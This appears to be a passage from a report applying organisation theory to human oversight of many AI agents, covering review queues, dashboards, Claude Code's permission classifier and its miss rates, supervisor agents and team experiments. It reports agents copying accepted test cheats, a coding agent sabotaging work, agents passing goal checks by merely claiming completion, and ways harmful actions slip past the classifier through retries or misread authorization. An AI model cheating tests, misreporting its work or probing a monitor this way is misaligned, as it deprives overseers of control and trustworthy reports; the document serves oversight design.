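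Starting new agents also seems to help. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. This is a good reason to end a team when its task ends, as Zhu proposes.

However, complete isolation would also block warnings. When the honest agents in the large networks posted messages about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30. In a smaller experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the system had already accepted it. The interface between units should therefore let them report a suspected fault before the receiving unit accepts the work.

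All of these experiments used programming problems that agents could not pass honestly, so the temptation to cheat was unusually strong. On the second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The results show that cheating can spread quickly through shared work, but not how often this happens in companies.

### When every unit has the same flaw

Separation does little to protect against faults that the units share. Suppose each of ten units has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, all ten units will practically never fail together. But if every fault comes from one flaw in a shared model, all ten will fail together in one month out of a hundred. Both cases average 0.1 failures per month, so a company can't detect the danger from its average failure rate.

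Regrouping agents can hide a flaw they share. When all 20 coding agents had one overseer, a fault in their model would have produced the same strange exception 20 times, and she would have looked for a common cause. With three product groups, each overseer sees six or seven of those exceptions, and with ten units, each unit produces only two. An overseer who sees only a couple of cases may correct them without looking for a common cause.

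The delayed reviews from the slack policy show how large this effect can be. The company reviews 48 reversible actions in two days. Suppose 5 percent of all actions contain the same mistake. One overseer who reviews all 48 has a 70 percent chance of seeing it at least twice, which is enough to suspect a pattern. If three overseers review 16 each and don't compare notes, each has only a 19 percent chance.

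Harm can also come from combining actions that are each acceptable alone. Invoicing, payroll and reporting might each release a set of statistics that identifies nobody, but anyone who combined the three could work out what a particular employee earns. Each overseer would see only her own unit's release and would be right to approve it.

Running units on different models could keep them from sharing the same flaws, and Vaid's results give this some support. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more often after seeing one. A unit running on Claude might have stopped the cheat at its boundary. But each of Vaid's large networks ran on a single model, so nobody has shown this in a mixed network.

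The same results also show that variety has limits. Models with different origins can share a weakness, as two open models from other developers also copied the cheat. The company also can't simply pick the model that resisted, because Vaid notes that another 2026 study found the opposite ranking, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

For errors that a test can catch, the company should first vary the models within each unit. If invoicing runs on one model and payroll on another, a flaw in one model affects fewer units, but nobody inside an affected unit is better placed to notice it. If every unit uses one model for coding and another for testing, a flaw in the coding model reaches all the units, but the testers are more likely to catch it. Suppose coders make a certain mistake in 5 percent of changes and testers normally miss one mistake in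 ten. If the testers' misses are independent of the coders' mistakes, 0.5 percent of changes go out with the mistake. If the testers always miss this mistake, all 5 percent do. However, each extra model gives overseers more work, because they have to learn how it tends to fail.

The other remedy is a small number of checks across all the units. These can catch both shared flaws and accumulated harm, which using different models cannot do. Head offices used central audit staff similarly. In Zhu's design, a supervisor can read samples of every unit's records, plant known defects and halt a task, but can't approve or change anything. Units don't wait for the supervisor's approval, so the checks don't recreate the central queue that separation was meant to remove.

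For the software company, three checks would cover most of the risk: reading a random sample of reviews from all the units together, comparing the causes of recent exceptions across units, and looking at totals that are not visible within any single unit, such as all the data released to one recipient. If the checks take ten minutes of the overseers' combined time each hour, utilization rises from 62.5 to 68 percent, still well below the original 83.

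The company can also track whether faults are spreading from one unit to another. Zhu proposes dividing the number of faulty outputs downstream by the number of faults that caused them. If three bad changes in invoicing led to twelve wrong results in payroll and reporting, the ratio is 4. A rising ratio would suggest that the interfaces between units let too much through or that the boundaries are in the wrong place.

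An AI supervisor could do some of this work, but Zhu acknowledges that agents with separate contexts can still share blind spots if they use the same model, sources and criteria. If the supervisor runs on the same model as the units, it may miss a mistake they share. A person should therefore read at least part of the sample, and ordinary software can add up the totals.

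## Expanding capacity with information systems

Slack and separation reduce the number of exceptions that reach overseers. Information systems help overseers handle the exceptions that remain. These systems range from a plain log file to a second AI model that approves or rejects each action.

Galbraith identified three main choices in designing an information system. The first is decision frequency, or how often decision makers receive new information and revise their plans. The second is the use of a formal language, such as a company's accounts, to convey more information in fewer symbols. The third is the decision mechanism, meaning who or what makes the decision, such as a manager, a manager with assistants or a computer. Galbraith warned that sending more information more often may overload the decision maker. A company that increases the flow therefore also needs a more compact language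 or a stronger decision mechanism.

### Logs and dashboards

A log records what an agent did, but the overseer has to do all the judging and rarely has time to read it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that one task from a user leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, which would take almost 13 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A dashboard reduces the log to a few states, such as running, finished or waiting for an answer.

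Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. The developers watched for agents that had finished, had a question, had hit an error, or were taking unusually long. Questions and errors needed the fastest response, but the developers missed them most often.

The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs alongside ordinary coding agents. Before work starts, a planning screen shows which tasks depend on one another or change the same file. During the work, the tool logs each session and shows every agent's state on a dashboard. An agent's card turns yellow and blinks when the agent has a question.

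Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tested ParallelPilot. Each had 20 minutes to work on one small app with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes on another with only GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of app and tool. Each app came with six tickets, or small coding tasks.

| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
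|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63 percent and tracking became much easier, but the last two differences could easily be due to chance. Developers could tell more easily when an agent needed them, but they didn't feel better able to correct it.

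The study did not measure how many errors participants caught. Participants did not have to review the code, and the researchers checked only that each completed ticket matched a real change. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary setup. One said that with the tool they ended up "not thinking as hard". Others said that checking each session by hand, which the dashboard made unnecessary, had refreshed their memory of what the agent was doing.

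The test also evaluated planning, logging and the dashboard together. In an exploratory analysis, developers who reported larger gains in planning tended to have larger increases in completed tickets, while those who reported larger gains in monitoring tended to feel more efficient. A sample of sixteen is too small to be sure, but the planning screen may have produced much of the extra output.

People don't always act on a clear warning. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye, Zou and colleagues in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their work. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code.

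In the software company, suppose better displays cut the average review from 5 minutes to 4.5 because overseers find the relevant part of the log faster. With 60 agents, the load falls from 150 minutes of review an hour to 135, and utilization falls from 83 percent to 75. If the three overseers share a queue, the mean wait falls from 7 minutes to 3.4. A 10 percent cut in review time halves the wait because the overseers were close to their limit. It does little to support the expansion to 120 agents, which would need 270 minutes of review an hour when the overseers have only 180. At the old utilization, they could handle only 66 agents.

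These benefits count only if the shorter reviews are as good as the longer ones. To check this, the company can plant the same faults in cases that overseers review with and without the new display, then compare the minutes spent and the faults found.

### Standard reports

A standard report is a formal language in Galbraith's sense. The company could require every escalation to state the proposed action, what it affects, how long it will remain reversible, and the evidence that it is needed. Overseers then know where to find each item, and software can sort and count the escalations.

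Argyres (1999), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Coordination*, describes how four firms designed the B-2 stealth bomber almost entirely by computer, using a common database of part designs and an advanced system for structural analysis. Argyres argues that these shared systems gave the firms a common technical language, so they could fit their designs together with much less direction from a central authority. An engineer at one firm could look up a part instead of asking a manager to find out about it from another firm. The study covers one project with no comparison case, and its findings may not carry over to overseeing AI agents, because engineers can describe an aircraft part far more exactly than an overseer can describe whether a customer would object to a change.

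Galbraith saw the same limit in vertical information systems, which he thought worked well for data that people can express in numbers or fixed terms. When the important facts are ambiguous, it may be easier to move the decision to where the information is. An agent can fill in every field of a form correctly and still leave out the reason a request is unusual, because the form has no field for it. The company can test its form by having a second overseer judge a random sample of cases using the full records, and noting which facts changed the decision.

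### Ranking by urgency

Ranking software leaves each decision to the overseer but sets the order in which she makes them. This doesn't reduce the work, but it changes how long each exception waits. Suppose one in five of the software company's 30 hourly exceptions is urgent, and every exception takes five minutes to handle. In the queueing model with a shared queue, exceptions wait 7 minutes on average without ranking. If overseers always take urgent exceptions first, those wait 1.4 minutes on average and the rest wait 8.4, so the overall average is still 7 minutes.

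At 120 agents, ranking would hide the overload from a manager who watched only the urgent cases. The overseers could promptly answer all 12 urgent exceptions an hour, but they would have time for only 24 of the other 48, so the queue of less urgent cases would grow by 24 an hour.

If the software ranks a dangerous case too low, overseers reach it later than they would without ranking, because they review every case marked urgent first. They should therefore also review a random sample of cases from the bottom of the list. If many of those turn out to be urgent, the ranking is wrong. The age of the oldest low-ranked case shows whether anyone is still reviewing that part of the list.

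### Machine-written summaries

Unlike a ranking, a summary determines which facts the overseer sees. A 200-word summary of a 3,200-word session takes 48 seconds to read instead of 13 minutes. ParallelPilot's logger keeps three versions of each session: the raw record, a medium-length account and a brief summary for tracking progress. Long and colleagues recommend making the code and evidence easy to reach from the summary when someone has to judge the work.

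A summary may repeat the agent's claims as if they were facts. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a related problem with a feature that keeps an agent working until it reaches a goal. A second model reads the conversation and classifies the goal as met, not yet met, or impossible to meet. This model does not open files or run commands. It can judge a goal such as "all tests in this folder pass" because the agent runs the tests and the results appear in the conversation. But if the goal is "finish the project", the agent can pass this check just by announcing that the project is finished.

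The software company could have its summaries quote test results directly and label everything else as the agent's own account. It could test the summaries by planting failures in some session records and counting how often the summaries mention them. It could also have two overseers judge the same cases, one from the summaries and the other from the full records. If they often disagree, the summaries are leaving out important facts.

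### How Claude Code's permission check works

An automated check changes the decision mechanism, because it replaces the overseer's decision in most cases. Auto mode, Anthropic's check for Claude Code, is a well-documented example.

Claude Code first checks each action against simple rules. These allow tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, along with edits inside the project folder and any narrow exceptions the user has set. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block it. Anthropic explains that the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding.

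The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, because these may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A separate scanner looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them. As a result of these removals, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If an agent cancels a job by number, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

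The classifier blocks actions based on more than 20 default rules, which cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, running code from untrusted sources, and bypassing reviews on shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorized the action. For example, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" is not allowed to delete branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

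When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's instructions look as if they came from a user, so everything it does may seem authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over. When the results come back, it checks the second agent's actions, but by then it can only attach a warning.

A blocked agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer route. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the session instead.

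These limits keep most false alarms away from people. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. If the software company's 60 agents took 6,000 actions an hour, the check would raise 24 false alarms an hour. Sending each one to an overseer would increase exceptions from 30 to 54 an hour, but few would reach an overseer because a blocked agent usually finds another route. At this rate, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 false alarms, so a handover usually means that something in the task keeps conflicting with the rules.

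The limits are less reassuring against an agent that keeps trying harmful routes. If the check misses 17 percent of dangerous actions and attempts are independent, an agent that tries three different routes has a 43 percent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are probably not independent, since the same feature of a request may reveal the danger each time. Even so, a company should not assume that blocking one attempt has stopped the agent.

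The check can greatly reduce overseers' load. Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If a third of the software company's 30 hourly exceptions were permission requests and these fell to a ninth, overseers would receive about 21 exceptions an hour and their utilization would fall from 83 percent to 59 percent. Utilization would fall less if permission requests took less than the average five minutes. The reduction would also overlap with the reduction from slack, because both policies remove some of the same requests. The check cannot settle other exceptions, such as two contradictory requirements.

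### How much the check misses

In the trial with 1,053 paid testers, the check missed 11 percent of clearly dangerous commands. Other tests give different rates.

| Dangerous actions tested | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before and after Anthropic improved the check | 12%, then 7% |

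The real actions are the closest to everyday work, but there were only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. They were also all actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, and dangerous actions that nobody noticed may be harder to catch. The first stage alone missed only 6.6 percent of these actions, so the second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through.

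In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

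*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests for this weakness by presenting the same operation in four authorization contexts, so a check cannot succeed just by recognizing dangerous commands. A small model judged both cases correctly in 4 of 24 linked pairs, while a larger model from the same family did so in 23. The software company could build similar pairs from its own work, such as a deletion that the customer requested and the same deletion without a request. Scoring by pair would expose a check that blocked everything, since it would get half of the individual cases right but fail every pair.

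Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

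The fall from 12 to 7 percent was measured across both these unseen attacks and the ones Anthropic had used to improve the check. If the old version missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks, the new one would miss 6 of those plus about 2 of the other 88, or about 8 in total. So most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns that 7 percent is not the miss rate in normal use.

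How much a check adds to an agent's own caution is also worth testing. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, using instructions hidden in content that the agents read. No attacks succeeded against Claude models with the check, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 percent of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8 percent succeeded with OpenAI's own automated reviewer.

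### The comparison in real use

Anthropic also looked at harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 percent of sessions with the automated check and 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval. The rate was lower with the automated check at every level of severity.

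Anthropic included only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it analyze their data. This selection can create a gap between the two modes' rates of serious harm even when both are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 24. If they also flag 976 harmless sessions with the automated check and 357 with manual approval, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 2.4 and 6.3 percent. More harmless sessions could be flagged with the automated check if the safety systems flag sessions where an agent attempted something dangerous but the check blocked it.

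Users also choose which mode to use. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that he switches to manual review when an agent works on live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore include more work where a mistake can cause serious damage. On the other hand, sessions with the automated check tend to run longer without interruption, which gives agents more chances to do harm and would make the check look worse than it is.

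The result is still encouraging, because it is consistent with the trial and comes from real work. But it cannot show that switching to the check would cut a company's serious harm by more than half. To find out, a company could assign similar tasks to the two modes at random and grade a random sample of sessions from each.

### Which tools let one overseer handle more agents

In a model published in 2000, the economist Luis Garicano explained why some tools let a manager supervise more people and others do not. Workers in his model face problems, some common and some rare. They learn to solve the common ones and refer the rest to a manager. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, use a simple version:

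profit per worker = 1 − (a × z + w) − h × (1 − F(z)) × (a + m)

A worker whose problems are all solved produces output worth 1. The worker learns a share z of the possible types of problem, at a cost of a × z, and earns a wage w. The worker can then solve a fraction F(z) of problems and refers the remaining 1 − F(z) to a manager. Each referral takes h units of the manager's time. The manager has learned every type of problem, which costs a, and earns m.

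The firm should teach workers another type of problem as long as the teaching costs less than the manager's time it saves. Since workers learn the most common problems first, each additional type saves less of the manager's time. The firm should stop when a = h × f(z) × (a + m), where f(z) is the frequency of the last type learned. A manager's span, the number of workers one manager can support, is 1 / (h × (1 − F(z))).

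To see what happens when costs change, suppose that m is 0.8 and that the frequency of problems falls in a straight line from the most common type to zero for the rarest.

| Case | Problems workers solve themselves | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: a = 0.2, h = 0.25 | 84% | 25 |
| Learning costs half as much: a = 0.1 | 95% | 81 |
| Asking costs half as much: h = 0.125 | 36% | 12.5 |

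When learning becomes easier, workers can solve more problems themselves, so one manager can support more of them. When asking becomes easier, the firm benefits from teaching workers less and having them refer more problems to the manager. In this example, each question takes less time, but workers ask four times as many, so the manager's span halves. With other patterns of problems, the span can grow. The model therefore predicts that workers will have less autonomy when asking becomes easier, but it makes no general prediction about span.

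Bloom and colleagues illustrate the contrast with nurses, who can now look up and treat many complaints without calling a doctor, and ambassadors, who once decided questions of war and peace but now take instructions from home. They tested the model on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In a survey, they asked plant managers how much they could decide without head office, how much their workers could decide, and how many people reported to them directly. They matched the answers with records of each firm's software.

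Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that brings a company's data on orders, stocks and staff into one system. Where workers used computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, they had more autonomy and plant managers had more direct reports. Plant managers had less autonomy in firms with internal communication networks, but the networks had no clear effect on workers' autonomy or on the number of direct reports.

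Firms choose their own software, so those that already delegated more may have bought different tools. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the software vendor SAP has its headquarters. Firms closer to it were more likely to use planning software, for reasons that probably had little to do with how they delegated. With this method, the effect on plant managers' autonomy became larger. Bloom and colleagues had no such method for the design tools, so the evidence on span, which matters most to the software company, is only a correlation. It is also small, since a 60 percent increase in the use of design tools went with a rise in span of only 0.4 percent.

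Applied to agents, the model suggests investing first in tools that let them answer their own questions, such as a searchable record of overseers' past decisions, up-to-date documentation and fast tests. A dashboard or an "ask a person" button mainly makes asking easier. It can still increase span, as it did in the ParallelPilot study, but only if the agents do not ask many more questions. In the software company, the time saved by 4.5-minute reviews disappears if exceptions rise by 11 percent, from 30 to just over 33 an hour. The company sets the rules for when its agents escalate, so it can keep those rules unchanged when it introduces the new display and monitor the number of questions.

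### Who checks the checker

The tools also need attention, and people at Anthropic already spend a growing share of their sessions managing agents. The better displays save the software company's overseers a combined 15 minutes an hour, or two hours a day, but the overseers would gain no time if they spent two hours a day maintaining the displays.

An automated check needs even more upkeep. By default, Anthropic's check treats only the agent's current code repository as trusted, so a company has to list the servers and services that count as its own. If the company lists one by mistake, the check may let data leave the company. Customers also adjust the rules. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Anthropic that he had stopped the check from approving messages to other people. He also said that letting employees build their own workflows without collecting records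 of agents' activity would be "very dangerous".

Records can mislead, though. Gusto found that about 10 percent of its session transcripts included a blocked action, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful. But a check that wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions would produce the same figure if each session had 26 actions, all harmless. Someone has to read a sample of the blocked actions to learn whether the blocks are justified.

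Most of that sample would probably be false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 of the software company's actions is dangerous and the check misses 17 percent of those. In an hour, it would block about 0.5 dangerous actions and 24 harmless ones. An overseer who reads mostly false alarms may start to dismiss all alarms, as plant operators did.

Reading a sample of approved actions would be even less productive. The check would approve about 60,000 actions every ten hours, and about one of them would be dangerous. An overseer who read 100 random approvals a day would find a dangerous action about once every 600 days.

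Testing the check with planted actions is much faster. The company can send the check 50 dangerous actions in a copy of its system, where they can do no harm. Even if the check blocks all 50, its true miss rate could be as high as 6 percent, so a perfect score is a reason to add harder cases. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the agents' model, the check or the list of trusted systems. It should include old cases as well as new ones, because Anthropic's improved check missed some attacks that the earlier version had caught.

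## Expanding capacity with lateral links, supervisor agents and more people

Lateral links can help with exceptions whose facts don't fit into a report. The software company can also expand capacity by hiring more overseers, or by placing supervisor agents between its overseers and the other agents. All of these measures use attention as well as add it, because people and agents who share decisions have to keep each other informed.

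### Galbraith's ladder of lateral links

Galbraith ranked lateral links by cost. He expected organizations to start with the cheapest and add others as their tasks became more uncertain.

The lateral link that takes the fewest resources is direct contact between two managers who share a problem. If two departments need each other constantly, one of them can appoint a liaison, such as an engineer who works in the factory and answers its questions about designs. A problem that involves several departments needs a task force, which disbands once it has found a solution. Recurring problems need a permanent team.

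If a team gets stuck because nobody leads it, the organization can appoint an integrator, such as a product manager, who leads joint decisions without authority over the people who carry them out. A linking manager is an integrator with some formal power, such as the right to approve budgets. The step that takes the most resources is the matrix, in which some people report to two bosses.

| Step | Among overseers | Among agents |
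|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | The payroll overseer messages the invoicing overseer about a date format | A testing agent returns a failing change to the coding agent |
| Liaison | One overseer per product group answers the other groups' questions | One agent per group handles all requests from other groups |
| Task force | Three overseers spend a day on a fault that has hit every group | Agents from each group trace the fault together, then shut down |
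| Team | Overseers compare the causes of exceptions every morning | A standing group of coding, testing and deployment agents plans each release |
| Integrating role | A release coordinator leads joint decisions but can't overrule the overseers | An agent collects each group's position and proposes a settlement for a person to approve |
| Linking manager | The coordinator also approves the shared computing budget | A supervisor agent can stop a release |
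| Matrix | An overseer reports to the heads of both payroll and security | Little use |

A matrix structure helps people because an employee with conflicting orders can make the two bosses negotiate. An agent with conflicting instructions has to either escalate every conflict, which adds to its overseers' load, or follow one set of instructions without telling anyone.

The upper steps require a lot of staff. Galbraith cited a 1967 study by Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, who found that integrators made up 22 percent of managers in successful plastics firms, where products changed quickly. The share was 17 percent in successful food firms and zero in successful container firms, whose products hardly changed. The figures fit Galbraith's theory, but they cover only three industries. They also leave out unsuccessful firms, so they cannot show that the integrators caused the success.

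### How many overseers 120 agents need

Without the reductions from slack, regrouping or better displays, 120 agents raise 60 exceptions an hour, which take 300 minutes to handle. Six overseers would be busy 83 percent of the time and seven 71 percent, so the company needs seven to keep utilization under 80 percent.

A larger team also answers faster at the same utilization if it shares one queue. At 83 percent utilization, an exception waits an average of 7 minutes with three overseers but only 3 minutes with six, because six overseers are less likely than three to all be busy at once.

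To share a queue, however, every overseer must be able to judge any exception, so they have to keep up with each other's work. Suppose each spends 2 minutes an hour with every colleague. With n overseers, the time left for exceptions is:

available minutes per hour = n × (60 − 2 × (n − 1))

| Overseers | Coordination per person, minutes an hour | Minutes left for the whole team | Utilization with 120 agents |
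|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 336 | 89% |
| 8 | 14 | 368 | 82% |
| 9 | 16 | 396 | 76% |
| 15 | 28 | 480 | 63% |
| 16 | 30 | 480 | 63% |
| 20 | 38 | 440 | 68% |

The company now needs nine overseers instead of seven. The extra two make up 22 percent of the team. The plastics firms had the same share, but this is a coincidence, because the company's figure depends on the assumed 2 minutes.

The sixteenth overseer adds no capacity, and each one after that reduces the total. At 80 percent utilization, a team of any size that coordinates this way can oversee at most about 153 agents.

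Liaisons raise that limit. Suppose three overseers handle invoicing, two handle payroll and two handle reporting. Overseers talk only to colleagues in their own group, except for one liaison per group, who also talks to the other two liaisons. Coordination then takes the whole team 32 minutes an hour instead of 84, and seven overseers are enough again, at 77 percent utilization. But each group now has its own queue. If each group's share of the exceptions matches its share of the overseers, the mean wait is roughly 5 to 8 minutes, compared with about 1 minute for nine overseers with a shared queue. The company would have to decide whether the shorter wait is worth two more salaries.

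Hiring more people to review permission prompts the way the testers in Anthropic's trial did would mostly produce more approvals.

### Span of control and layers

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the idea of a manager's span of control to agents and ask how many an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Research on human organizations provides no universal number. The right span depends on the goal, the field and how much the organization values reliability over cost. The software company now has 20 agents per overseer, and would have about 17 with seven overseers or 13 with nine.

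*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that greater autonomy can both widen the span and shorten the time a person has to intervene.

Once the span reaches its limit, an organization can grow only by adding layers. If everyone has a span of ten, one person can direct ten agents, or 100 through ten supervisors, or 1,000 through a further layer. But each added layer puts the person further from the agents. If each layer passes on nine out of ten facts that matter, a person with one layer between them and the agents learns 90 percent of those facts, and a person with three layers learns 73 percent.

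Layers of manager agents can perform well at a task. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* tested them in 25 simulated wildfire missions with up to 50 worker agents. Some managers divided up work that agents could do in parallel, others took their groups through phases in a fixed order, and managers could also supervise other managers. Hierarchies that people designed for each mission scored 64 percent higher on average than four earlier systems, and those designed by language models scored 44 percent higher. The scores measured how well the missions went, not whether a person could have noticed or stopped a bad decision.

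### What a supervisor agent changes

The automated check in Claude Code judges single actions. A supervisor agent can also assign work, answer questions and settle disputes, so it can take over many more exceptions.

Suppose the software company installs twelve supervisor agents, each in charge of ten others, and the supervisors settle 60 percent of the 60 hourly exceptions. The overseers handle the remaining 24 and review one in six of the 36 that the supervisors settled. This takes 150 minutes of work an hour, so the same three overseers could manage 120 agents at their current utilization of 83 percent.

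Whether the company gains depends on how often the supervisor agents are wrong. If 5 percent of their decisions are mistakes and each takes 100 minutes to repair, repairs take 180 minutes of work every hour, which is all the time three overseers have. The arrangement saves time only if fewer than about 4 percent of decisions are wrong, not counting mistakes the overseers would also have made. A supervisor agent also chooses which cases to pass to the overseers, so they may never see a mistake it fails to recognize.

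*Project Vend* (2025) describes Anthropic's trial of a supervisor agent in a small shop in its San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, but it lost money by giving away too much. Anthropic then added a second agent as chief executive that could set targets and approve financial decisions.

Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. The chief executive refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

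Anthropic concluded that the chief executive may have hurt the business, and said that the chief executive shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before answering, helped more. A separate agent that made custom merchandise was also more successful. This was one shop, with 2025 models and many changes at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It does show that a supervisor can look strict about discounts, for example, while giving the money away in other ways.

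*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents that monitor other agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring finds problems but doesn't prevent them.

The agents below a supervisor may also be too obedient. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can keep a junior crew member from speaking up. Agents trained to follow instructions may likewise be reluctant to challenge a supervisor. If one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a misunderstanding at the top can pass down the whole chain unquestioned. They propose, but have not tested, training or building agents to stop and ask for human confirmation when a request is permitted but doesn't make sense in context.

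### Experiments with teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of team structures, covering 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with nine models from three companies. The tasks included financial analysis, web research, office work and software repair. Every team had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget as a single agent on the same task.

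| Team | Who communicates | Tasks solved | Extra turns compared with one agent | Error growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 46.6% | None | 1.0 |
| Independent | Nobody, and software joins the outputs together | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | All agents, in rounds of debate | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | A lead agent with each worker | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | As in centralized teams, plus some workers with each other | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

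The error growth figures in the last column are weaker evidence for a lead agent than they seem. They estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, which is difficult to interpret for independent teams because their members never coordinate. Independent teams failed 63 percent of tasks, compared with 53 percent for a single agent, so their figure of 17.2 does not mean they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error growth on its own did not predict how well they performed.

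The type of task mattered more than the structure. Centralized teams scored 81 percent higher than a single agent in financial analysis, where agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In a planning game whose steps had to follow a fixed order, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. In software repair, the work closest to the running example, teams did 2 to 15 percent worse. These results fit Thompson's distinction between pooled and sequential work.

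The main comparison used teams of no more than four agents, so it provides little evidence about teams of 120. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. Current models exceed that on many benchmarks, so accuracy is probably a weaker reason for building teams now than it was in 2025. The study measured only task performance, and no person oversaw the agents while they worked.

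*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolated one feature of hierarchy, the manager's power to send work back. Teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) wrote business reports about 43 laptops, using product details and customer reviews. Each laptop got one report from a flat team, whose manager could only comment, and one from a hierarchical team, whose manager could order up to two revisions. Everything else was the same within each pair of reports, including which model played which role.

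A panel of five AI models rated the flat teams' reports slightly higher for clarity and for usefulness (4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.62). The hierarchical teams used 51.5 percent more tokens, the units of text that models process. Their first drafts were about as good as the flat teams' reports by every text measure, so the difference arose during revision. Writers kept most of their draft, added qualifications and softened their claims. The final reports contained 53 percent more words such as "may" and "could".

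The quality gap is small, and human raters did not confirm it. Two raters compared 20 pairs and preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to chance. There is stronger evidence that the text itself changed. The agents could check product specifications against the listing, and the specifications were correct in 85 of the 86 reports, so the manager had almost no specification errors to fix. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should be able to order a revision when it can verify a fault, but not when it can only offer an opinion.

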